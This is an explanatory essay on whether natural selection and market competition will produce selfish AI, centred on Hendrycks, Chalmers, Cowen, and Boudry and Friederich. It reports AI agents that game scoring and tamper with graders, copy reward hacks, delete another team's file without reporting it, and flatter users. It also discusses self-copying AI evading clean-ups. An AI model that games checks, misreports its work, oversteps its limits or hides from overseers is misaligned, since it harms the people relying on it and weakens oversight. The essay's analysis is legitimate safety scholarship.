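None of these studies found an agent that wanted to survive or reproduce. Evidence for such a drive would be an agent that gave up part of its score to stay in the archive, or that resisted deletion when resisting earned it nothing. The agent that removed the markers isn't evidence of this, because breaking the instruction raised its score. Zhang and colleagues monitored their agents' code changes and reported no harmful or malicious behavior, apart from what the scoring experiment might suggest about its detector.

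The experiments were also unlikely to produce such a drive. The Darwin Gödel Machine created only 80 agents per run, and few had a long ancestry because they branched into many lines. Its archive kept every working agent, so a fear of removal would have given an agent little advantage. People also set the selection criterion throughout in both AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, whereas systems that copy themselves outside anyone's control would face different pressures.

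### How close this is to Chalmers's scenario

Chalmers considered evolution as a way to create intelligence, whereas these methods start with a model that is already intelligent. Creating intelligence by evolution alone might take far more computing. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates how much computing it would take to repeat what natural evolution did.

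They assumed that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has 100,000 neurons, roughly as many as a fruit fly. This gives 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiplied by ten to include other animals. They then assumed that a computer had to simulate a billion years of these nervous systems in one year. With a simple neuron model, which takes about 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, this would require 10³⁷ operations per second. Cruder and more detailed models gave a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, although their own figures seem to put the lower end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and they concluded that even another century of Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power, would not be enough.

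An engineer could avoid much of this work. In nature, some of it goes into immune systems, mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring, and selection isn't directed at intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom thought an engineer might reduce the work by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, but saw no good way to tell which. They also worried that intelligence may have evolved here only through extraordinary luck, a doubt Chalmers took up in his reply. Current methods haven't settled either question, because nobody has had to evolve intelligence from nothing.

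Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role partly because of these doubts, and it has also been secondary in practice. His reply to the engineer Igor Aleksander has held up better. Aleksander had objected that building a mind greater than a human one would require complete knowledge of our own. Chalmers answered that evolution and machine learning could both produce such a mind without that knowledge. Machine learning has since produced very capable systems that their makers only partly understand.

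In one respect, these methods look more like his intelligence explosion than like his picture of artificial evolution, because AI systems now help improve AI systems. AlphaEvolve speeds up the training of the language model that writes its edits, and the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite their own code. A language model that changes a program for a reason is not mutating it at random. But each change still has to pass some test before the system keeps it, and for now people choose the tests.

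## Hendrycks' argument that competition selects for selfish AI

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition takes away much of the control that people seem to have over what evolves. People choose the tests in AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, but a company has to choose AI systems that help it beat its rivals, and an army has to choose systems that win wars. He regards this as natural selection, even if nobody is running an evolutionary algorithm.

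### The argument in steps

In a 2023 paper, Hendrycks argues that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

1. A population evolves by natural selection if its members vary, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.
2. AI systems will meet these conditions.
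3. Competition will make selection strong enough to overpower much of what people do to keep AI safe.
4. Natural selection tends to favor selfish behavior, and the usual exceptions, such as kin selection and reciprocity, would not lead AIs to help humans.
5. So the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. (From 1 to 4.)
6. Selfish AIs that are more capable than people could take control of the future away from them.

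Hendrycks thinks steps 1 and 2 bring AI risk out of "the realm of speculation" and leave only a question of degree. But the degree matters a great deal. In the earlier Price equation example, non-deferential agents left more offspring in every generation, and deference still took over because designers retrained enough of those agents. The argument therefore depends mainly on step 3, and Hendrycks is inconsistent about how sure he is of it. In his lecture slides, he says at one point that natural selection will dominate and at another that it may.

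Hendrycks expects strong selection if there are many kinds of AI, if competition is fierce and if AIs adapt quickly. How long selection takes depends on the length of a generation. A variant that starts as one system in a thousand and spreads 1% faster than the rest needs about 700 generations to become the majority. If a generation is a three-month cycle of training and release, that takes 175 years. He expects AIs that design other AIs to fit several generations into a few minutes. At that rate, the variant might become the majority in a day.

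### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions in step 1. Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary because customers want different things from them, and because a varied group of systems makes fewer mistakes than a single one. He contrasts this with an optimistic story that he considers highly improbable. In it, a lab called OpenMind invents human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody builds a rival, so the good intentions of OpenMind's researchers shape nearly every advanced system.

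Hendrycks calls the heredity condition "retention", and argues that it requires only similarity between one version and the next, not reproduction. A company can modify its last model, imitate a competitor's, or use an old model to produce training data for a new one. Even a model trained from scratch usually inherits its predecessors' architecture and data. Web browsers don't reproduce, but the design of Google's Chrome spread to its main rival. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022 in favor of Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

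Hendrycks is right that reproduction isn't necessary for natural selection, but similarity between successive models isn't enough. Suppose two companies' models differ in how readily they defer, and both companies train their next models from scratch on much the same text. The new models will resemble the old ones in most respects. But if the new models don't differ in deference, the old models' relative popularity will have no lasting effect on that trait. In the breeder's equation, the heritability of deference would be zero. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version of the conditions, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, that requires differences between models to carry over to their successors. AI systems may well meet that version too, since companies tend to reuse their own training methods, but this is harder to establish for any particular trait.

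The last condition, that some variants spread faster, is the easiest to meet. People adopt AI systems that are accurate and cheap. They also adopt systems that only appear useful, and keep ones that would be troublesome to remove.

The arithmetic market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated was designed to meet all three conditions, although its agents differed only in their written instructions. In eight of the ten runs in which the market charged for text, the whole final population descended from one of the 20 founding agents. This never happened when agents died and reproduced at random. Selection can evidently act quickly on very little variation, but the researchers chose how harsh their market was, and real markets may be less harsh.

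### How competition would favor selfishness

In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines a chief executive who gives an AI assistant simple jobs such as drafting emails. It does them well, so the executive lets it run the inbox, then spend money, then plan whole marketing campaigns. Checking its work begins to seem wasteful. Companies that give their AIs less freedom fall behind, and eventually the executive is in charge only in name.

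Hendrycks argues that the AIs with the fewest scruples do best under these conditions. In the 2023 paper, he compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it, or to risk getting caught only if the profits exceed the fines. Suppose an illegal shortcut would earn $50,000 and carry a 10% risk of a fine. If the fine is $200,000, the shortcut is worth $30,000 on average, and only the less scrupulous agent takes it. If the fine is $600,000, the shortcut loses $10,000 on average, and neither agent takes it. The less scrupulous agent has all the other agent's options and more, so on average it should never do worse.

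That holds only if the agent judges the odds correctly and nobody treats it differently for being willing to cheat. A company might reasonably refuse to give its bank details to an AI that breaks rules whenever it can get away with it. An agent known to be honest gets opportunities that a cheat doesn't. Hendrycks would answer that the successful cheats will be those that pass for honest, so this part of his argument depends on how well people can tell the difference.

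Selection can also favor systems that are hard to switch off, even if none of them wants to survive. If two AIs do equally good work but one is tied into a company's daily operations, the company will find it easier to drop the other. This argument is persuasive for systems already in use, but a sensible company choosing which AI to buy might prefer one it could easily replace.

Military competition could be harsher. Hendrycks imagines commanders who believe that giving AI more control over weapons carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that they will certainly be defeated if they hold back and their enemy doesn't. They might accept the risk, and the enemy might reason the same way.

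Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. They can't do this with today's neural networks, which learn mostly from data. Developers accepted the loss of transparency because neural networks worked better. This is a good example of developers giving up a safety property that nobody wanted to remove, although a system can be opaque without being selfish.

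Hendrycks uses "selfish" very broadly. An AI that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed has behaved selfishly in his sense, even if it doesn't know what a human is. Step 5 could therefore be true in a world where obedient and useful AIs had taken most people's jobs. Step 6 requires something worse, such as AIs that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. He also gives reasons to expect those traits, but an AI can be selfish in the broad sense without having them.

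Hendrycks makes a stronger claim about AIs that can edit their own values. He expects them to end up valuing their own spread above everything else, because any other value would be a handicap. This follows only if the other values make an AI less competitive. An AI that loved music but put it off until it had beaten its rivals might compete just as well as one that valued only its own spread.

### Comparison with Chalmers and Christiano

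Hendrycks starts from the competitive pressure that Chalmers largely set aside, and his argument differs from Chalmers's warning in several ways.

| | Chalmers (2010) | Hendrycks (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Candidate systems in an evolving population | AI products and agents, including the goals and limits that users give them |
| Who selects | Left open, though designers can select for certain actions | Companies, armies and consumers under competitive pressure, and later AIs themselves |
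| What counts as fitness | Chances of reproduction | How widely a system's information spreads, whether by copying, imitation or continued use |
| Is an evolutionary algorithm needed? | Yes | No |

As the last row shows, Hendrycks' argument has a much wider scope than Chalmers's warning. It applies to a language model trained by gradient descent as soon as that model has competitors, while Chalmers's warning doesn't apply to such a model. Hendrycks also goes further by predicting that the most influential systems will probably be selfish, whereas Chalmers wrote only that evolved systems are not especially likely to defer.

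They also disagree about how much control selection gives designers. Hendrycks sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection, because people who breed AIs to be competitive select for the same traits the market would. He has since pointed to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. Some of its employees later left to found Anthropic, which was meant to focus more on safety but also came to sell AI products. These examples show that competition can change a company's plans, but not that it leaves the company no choice about how its AI behaves.

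The resemblance between the two arguments does not seem to come from direct influence. Hendrycks' paper never mentions Chalmers in its text or references, though it cites I. J. Good, whose work Chalmers also drew on.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, made a more similar argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He warned that training, like competitive economies and natural ecosystems, can give rise to "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence. Training searches through a huge number of possible network behaviors and keeps those that score well. A network that wanted influence would have as good a reason to score well as the robot program that wanted copies of itself. If many such systems ran important parts of the economy, they might cooperate with people until some crisis made it safe to stop, and then a great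 deal could fail at once.

Christiano describes selection within a single training process, whereas Hendrycks describes selection among AIs already in use. Christiano's argument also requires systems that seek influence, while Hendrycks' requires only that they gain it. The two processes could reinforce each other, since a network that sought influence would presumably be good at making itself hard to remove.

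### Hendrycks' remedies

Hendrycks proposes several layers of protection and admits that each has holes. He hopes that the holes won't line up.

One layer is better objectives, meaning the incentives developers use in training. To avoid committing an AI to a single moral theory, Hendrycks suggests a simulated "moral parliament" in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. Delegates who wanted to maximize happiness might favor replacing humans with digital minds, while followers of Kant would object. The two sides could compromise by keeping humans and making them as happy as possible.

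But training objectives have the same weaknesses as the fitness functions described earlier. Agents can score well without doing what the designer wanted, or behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did when they lowered their emissions during inspections. Hendrycks adds that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people learn to restrain themselves when they might get caught.

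Hendrycks therefore wants safeguards inside the AI as well. Developers might require it to report its beliefs honestly, add an artificial conscience that blocks immoral actions, or use other networks to inspect its workings. He worries that selection would favor AIs that get around these safeguards too. An AI that sincerely believed its harmful plan was good for people could pass any test of honesty. A mild form of this may already happen. In *Evolving Deception*, agents that had to win contracts while following instructions to behave well increasingly justified or played down their own deceptions.

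The remaining layer is institutions. Hendrycks would like AIs to band together against any AI that tries to seize power. He calls this alliance an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace. It would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if the AIs colluded against people. To prevent collusion, he wants the AIs to depend on humans, somewhat as the algae in a coral depend on it for shelter and give it up to 90% of the organic material they make. He concedes that evolution would work against this dependence, because AIs could do most things more efficiently without people.

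He also recommends regulating AI as strictly as aviation, setting limits by international agreement, and not giving AIs rights for the next several decades. Regulation fits his argument better than the other remedies because it changes the conditions of competition for every developer. If competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage, those who add an artificial conscience or a moral parliament on their own may fall behind.

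### Cowen's objection and later models

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen responded to Hendrycks' paper in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He asked why a paper about the end of human control contained no formal models, when economics and evolutionary biology are full of them. He also noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and asked whether he could talk Hendrycks down to 79%.

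Cowen wanted a model to include two simple facts. The first is that, at least in the early days, people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Few people want ruthless assistants. The second is that people can use incentive contracts, as employers do with workers they can't watch. If a worker doesn't mind risk, an employer can in theory get excellent work by charging the worker a fixed fee and letting them keep everything they earn beyond it. An AI that did no useful work would lose its funding.

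The point about contracts is the weaker one because, as Chalmers told Hanson, a very capable AI might have little reason to respect human law, and a contract gives little protection if one side can take the payment anyway. The point about pleasing people is much stronger, and *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, also disputes how far natural selection explains AI development. Hendrycks does not appear to have answered Cowen directly, but his paper contains part of an answer, which is that people reward AIs for what they believe is true or useful, so selection for pleasing people may produce flatterers.

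Later work has formalized some of this argument. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) called for more use of evolutionary game theory and for experiments on how well AI traits persist under selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) modeled an AI's fitness as the sum of its real ability and its skill at deceiving evaluators. Selection maximizes both, which is unsurprising because the model assumes that deception increases fitness and doesn't interfere with ability. The model suggests replacing human judgment with objective tests. AIs would then gain nothing by deceiving people, though they might still cheat on the tests.

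*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) comes closest to what Cowen asked for. In its model, each lineage of AI systems divides its activity between multiplying and serving people, which Lo and Zhao call alignment. An AI that serves people gives up a fraction c of its growth. In each generation, something the whole lineage shares, such as its weights or its data centers, fails with probability p. People then restore aligned AIs with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately people direct their help.

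If people help at random, selection eliminates alignment, even among AIs that can't survive without people. A lineage that makes people better off also benefits its rivals, which have paid nothing. If people mostly help the AIs that helped them, alignment works as insurance against shared failures. The share of aligned behavior that makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run is then

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

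where h is the lineage's ability to restore itself, divided by people's ability to restore it. A negative result means no alignment, and a result above 1 means full alignment. The fraction p/c is the value of the insurance. The rest is subtracted because some help reaches AIs that did nothing to earn it, and because a lineage that can repair itself has less need of insurance. If failures strike in 2% of generations and serving people costs 5% of growth, the formula gives these results.

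| Accuracy of people's help (s) | AI's self-repair relative to people's help (h) | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 40% |
| 90% | 0% | 28% |
| 80% | 0% | 7% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 100% | 41% | 0% |

Cowen's assumption that people reward AIs they like improves the outlook. If people also reward AIs when nothing has gone wrong, selection favors full alignment whenever (2s − 1) × B is at least c. Here s is the accuracy of the rewards, and B and c are the reward and the growth lost to alignment, both as fractions of normal growth. If alignment reduces growth by 5% and the reward is 10%, an accuracy of 75% is enough. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of rewards taking the place of relatedness.

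But Lo and Zhao also find several ways this can fail. AIs may learn to repair themselves, or become so numerous that each gets too little human help. People may stop checking which AIs deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits whether or not they check. Some alignment may also survive, but too little to keep the human population from shrinking. Alignment reached a safe level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures occurred. That figure depends on the chosen settings, including an assumption about how much self-directed AIs harm people, so it is not a forecast.

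Stricter control doesn't necessarily help either. In the model, weak penalties fail to discourage self-directed behavior, and very strong ones can make it more advantageous to fake compliance or evade the inspectors. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Penalties that produce real alignment have to continue or be replaced by rewards, because the model's AIs gradually stop serving people once doing so no longer benefits the AIs.

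## The objection that AI systems are domesticated

In Lo and Zhao's model, people keep AI systems aligned by rewarding the ones that serve them. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich think people already do something like this, and that Hendrycks gives it too little weight. In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*), they accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but dog breeding meets them too, and most dogs are friendly.

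### How Darwinian AI evolution is

Lewontin's minimal conditions leave open where variation comes from and why some variants leave more copies than others, so populations with little else in common can meet them. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed sorting these populations in what he calls a Darwinian space. Each dimension is one way a population can be more or less like a textbook case of natural selection, such as how accurately parents pass on their traits or how strongly success depends on those traits rather than on luck.

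Wild animals come close to the textbook case of evolution by natural selection. Empires are further from it, because successful ones grow and conquer their neighbors but have no offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal cases, because they copy themselves but don't mutate.

AI differs from wild animals in several ways, including the source of variation. Animals vary partly because of random copying errors, whereas a copied AI model normally matches the original exactly, and new versions differ because engineers changed them. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks never specifies which kind of variation he expects.

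AI companies also borrow ideas from one another, especially from those that publish their models, whereas an animal gets nearly all its genes from its parents. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens as lineages mix in this way. Bacteria are a less reassuring example, because they swap genes across lineages all the time and still evolve resistance to antibiotics.

AI agents can also pick up bad habits by copying each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which tested whether they would copy a teammate who cheated to pass an automated check. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared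 with 2% of the others. A breeder who removed the cheating agents from such a population might be too late, because their neighbors would already have learned to cheat.

Evolution mostly proceeds by small changes, but engineers can also make large leaps, such as replacing a whole system with one built from scratch. Aircraft designers, for example, relied partly on trial and error, but they knew enough physics to predict what a new wing would do. Such leaps make it harder for selfishness to build up over many generations, though they can also introduce a fault all at once.

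Boudry and Friederich put the most weight on foresight. People influence both which variants arise and which survive, and the choice of survivors matters more. Someone who always breeds from the gentlest puppies will get gentle dogs, even if every difference between the puppies comes from random mutation. Borrowing and large leaps affect how traits accumulate, but the breeder's preferences largely determine which ones do.

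### Friendly dogs and selfish genes

Biologists usually call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions. They differ in temperament, their puppies inherit some of the difference, and people often kill dogs that attack someone or stop them from breeding.

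Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's broad definition, which includes dog breeding, to show that AI evolves by natural selection. But his evidence that natural selection produces selfishness comes mainly from populations that nobody bred. This leaves a gap in his argument, but Hendrycks expects breeders and markets to favor the same traits, so the dispute depends on what people actually select AI systems for.

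Boudry, in a summary of the Boudry and Friederich paper, thinks AI systems are selected mostly for friendliness. When a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his spouse, its developer rushes to fix the chatbot. Some models have become so cautious that customers find them boring. People still decide which models to release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild.

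A domesticated AI could still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. Boudry replies that even hostile nations don't want weapons that turn on their makers. The commanders Hendrycks describes don't want them either, but they accept the risk because they fear losing the war more.

The word "selfish" adds to the confusion. The biologist Richard Dawkins called genes selfish because they act as if they were striving to get copied, and he stressed that such genes can build altruistic animals. A cocker spaniel's genes have spread because people like floppy ears and soft fur. Saying that the genes manipulate breeders adds nothing to this explanation, and it doesn't make the spaniel selfish. An AI can likewise be selfish in Hendrycks' broad sense without putting its own survival first.

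The concept of selfish replicators is more useful when people copy things without much thought. Superstitions and addictive habits can spread whether or not they benefit anyone. Boudry and Friederich regard ideas like these as undomesticated, and an AI trait that people reward without noticing could be undomesticated too.

An intelligent AI might also work out which traits its breeders want and fake them. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that in a Darwinian version of the argument, deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers stopping it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. Ofria's self-copying programs are at least a small precedent, since they evolved to get past his tests even though they had no motives to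 hide.

Domestication can also leave old instincts in place. Dogs still bite, and cattle struggle when people try to slaughter them. Boudry contrasts them with a cow-like animal in a Douglas Adams novel that wants diners to eat it. He suggests that developers might aim to make AI systems similarly willing to be switched off. AI systems have no wild ancestors to inherit instincts from, which should make this easier, although language models learn from a great deal of text written by people who don't want to die.

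### Competition that made technology safer

Fierce competition between companies doesn't make their products ruthless. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, which became much safer while airlines fought for passengers. Passengers care about safety, and an airline that neglects it can lose a lot of money. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy.

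Their other example is nuclear power, where early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. Standards rose instead, and nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, even counting accidents.

Aviation and nuclear power show that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, but regulation may have done more than customers to make them safe. Passengers can't inspect an aircraft's engines, so they rely on regulators and on investigators who publish what went wrong. Many of the people at risk from a reactor aren't choosing between suppliers, and Boudry himself gives much of the credit for nuclear safety to public fear of radiation. This fits well with Hendrycks' proposal to regulate AI as strictly as aviation.

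Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI will be harder to regulate than nuclear power. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on known dangers, such as a reactor losing its coolant, but a general-purpose AI can go wrong in countless ways. Engineers also understand reactors far better than neural networks. But Boudry and Friederich argue that selection isn't blind just because we don't understand the system, since breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA. Breeders did sometimes produce something harmful by accident, such as a poisonous variety of potato. They could discover the problem when someone fell ill, but an AI that cheats without leaving traces may remain popular.

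### GPT-4o and its users

The domestication argument assumes that people will select for traits that are good for them. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024, shows how this assumption can fail.

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards from several sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that an April 2025 update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

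The update then passed a second round of selection. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

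People controlled this process throughout, and nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that flattered users. The model flattered them anyway because they rewarded flattery, much as Hendrycks would predict. OpenAI noticed within days and reversed the change, which a wild population cannot do, though milder flattery might have lasted much longer.

GPT-4o's popularity later made it hard to retire. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Of 1,482 posts examined in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), 27% expressed an attachment to the model, such as a sense of companionship. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared the old model to a friend and said they had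 "cried all morning". Other users had practical complaints, and one called losing it without notice a huge blow to their business.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher who saw users' attachment to GPT-4o as a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Hendrycks describes systems that are hard to switch off even if they have no desire to survive. GPT-4o came close to being one, because its users resisted its withdrawal.

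They did not succeed. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates its appeal, because the company had restored it only for paying subscribers. Software developers kept access longer, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 14, 2027 as the end date for that access.

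The campaign continued anyway. In October 2026 a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). He compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. If OpenAI agreed, anyone with suitable computers could copy the model, and the company could no longer retire it.

OpenAI said that feedback from the model's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including improvements to personality and controls for warmth. This is retention in Hendrycks' sense, because a trait that users liked influenced later models after the original was gone. Warmth is not the same as flattery, though, and a careful developer could try to keep the warmth without the flattery.

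### How often AI agents cheat

Users may never see the harm an AI system does to other people, unlike the flattery they reward. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion, so the person who asked for the space would have had no reason to complain.

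The test comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. Each model's result is an average over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
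| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures support Boudry and Friederich's view. Leading commercial models cheated least, so a company can evidently sell a very capable AI that seldom cheats, at least on these tests. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated less than Opus 5. However, the estimates are rough, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

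A single set of results can't show the direction of selection, because it doesn't include how widely people use each model or what its successors inherit. Suppose two models have equal shares of the market, and one cheats in 1% of runs and the other in 60%. The average cheating rate is 30.5%. If customers prefer the model that cheats more and its share grows to 60%, the average rises to 36.4%. If its developer then retrains it to cheat in 20% of runs, the average falls to 12.4%, so cheating becomes rarer than it was at the start even though customers preferred the model that cheated more.

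Different tests can also give conflicting results. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one at the top of the table, took unsanctioned actions more often than its predecessors. To find out what the market favors, researchers would need to repeat the same tests on successive models and check whether the more honest ones gained users.

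Publishing the results could change what the market favors. Airlines compete on safety partly because their accidents are public, and a buyer who can compare cheating rates has a reason to choose an honest model. Developers would then have a reason to lower their models' measured cheating rates, which they could do by making the models more honest or by making them better at recognizing the test.

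### When AI systems go feral

Boudry and Friederich accept a conditional version of Hendrycks' argument. Animals that escape human control and choose their own mates go feral, and AI systems could do something similar by copying themselves without supervision. If the copies varied and competed for computing time and money, blind selection could favor those best at surviving and eliminating rivals. Such systems might seek dominance and resist being switched off.

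This could happen by accident or on purpose. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined an army breeding the ultimate soldier in a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory. The winners use the factory to build their offspring. The army would own the park, but it would not choose which robots reproduced.

The two philosophers' views moved closer together. Friederich still worries about other dangers from AI but became less worried that evolution would make it selfish, while Boudry came to take that risk more seriously. They agree that AI systems stay domesticated only as long as people control which ones get copied.

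## AI systems that copy themselves without human control

To escape human breeding, an AI system would have to copy itself, which people now do for it. It would need to obtain computing resources, by paying for them or taking them, then copy its weights and the software that runs them onto a new machine and start them up. It would then have to keep the copy running long enough to make another, while people tried to find and delete it.

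A population of self-copying AI systems grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before somebody removes it. If a copy makes a new one every ten days and survives for five days on average, it leaves an average of half a copy. A thousand copies become 500 in the next generation, then 250, and eventually none. If copies survive for 20 days on average, each leaves two, and a thousand become about a million in ten generations.

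A population of AI systems can grow by copying itself without evolving. Copies of a model are normally exact, so even a million of them may lack the variation that Lewontin's conditions for evolution require. A model that can copy itself also might never do so, so evidence about what models can do needs to be kept separate from evidence about what they tend to do. Neither kind of evidence settles whether the copies would evolve.

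### A warning from evolutionary biology

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist known for his work on the largest changes in the history of life.

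They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and people gradually lose control. One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, with its parasites and cheats. They think catastrophe is less likely under breeding, but that current methods are drifting away from breeding. Their distinction is close to Boudry and Friederich's contrast between domesticated and feral AI.

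AI could evolve much faster than animals, partly because its copies can inherit acquired traits. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the strength their parent gained from work, but a model that learns a skill can pass the changed weights to its copies. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this Lamarckian evolution, after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, and distinguishes it from selection among existing variants and from cases where agents themselves direct the search for improvements. It could change values for better or worse, since a copy would also inherit any restraint its parent had learned and keep it until selection or further learning removed it.

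The other feature is borrowing ready-made components. A language model might identify a capability it lacks, find public code that provides it and add that code to itself. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), compares this to bacteria picking up resistance genes from other lineages without needing the right mutation themselves. Developers already share small sets of extra weights, called adapters, and merge whole models, as in the Sakana AI experiments described earlier.

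Müller and colleagues think the danger could come well before human-level AI. They give the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but changes the behavior of mammals in ways that help it spread. A replicator can also do harm without manipulating anyone. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts their example of cyanobacteria, which filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier life. AI systems and people use the same electricity and other resources, so Müller and colleagues expect an efficient replicator to divert some of what people need.

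Rabies shows that manipulating a host doesn't require intelligence, but the virus's ancestors evolved inside animals for a very long time. A newly escaped AI system would have no such history of manipulating people in order to spread, although it would have learned a lot about people from their writing.

### How control can select for escape

Müller and colleagues doubt that even carefully managed breeding of AI would stay safe. Farmers have mostly selected plants and animals for traits that don't help them escape, such as sweeter beets or more milk, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might help them escape. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the researchers also warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for whatever gets around it, as antibiotics select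 for resistant bacteria.

Repeated clean-ups could quickly favor copies that are good at hiding. Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI system are running without human control, and ten of them are better at hiding than the rest. A clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the hiders, leaving about 100 ordinary copies and five hiders. Both kinds then multiply a hundredfold, and the defenders repeat the clean-up. This time about 100 ordinary copies and 250 hiders survive. Hiders have gone from 0.1% of the population to about 71%, so the next clean-up would delete a much smaller share of the copies.

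The calculation applies only if a few copies hide from the start or copies can become ones that hide later. If all the copies were identical and never learned anything, a control method that worked once should keep working. Müller and colleagues' warning about control therefore applies fully only once AI systems both copy themselves and vary in ways their copies inherit.

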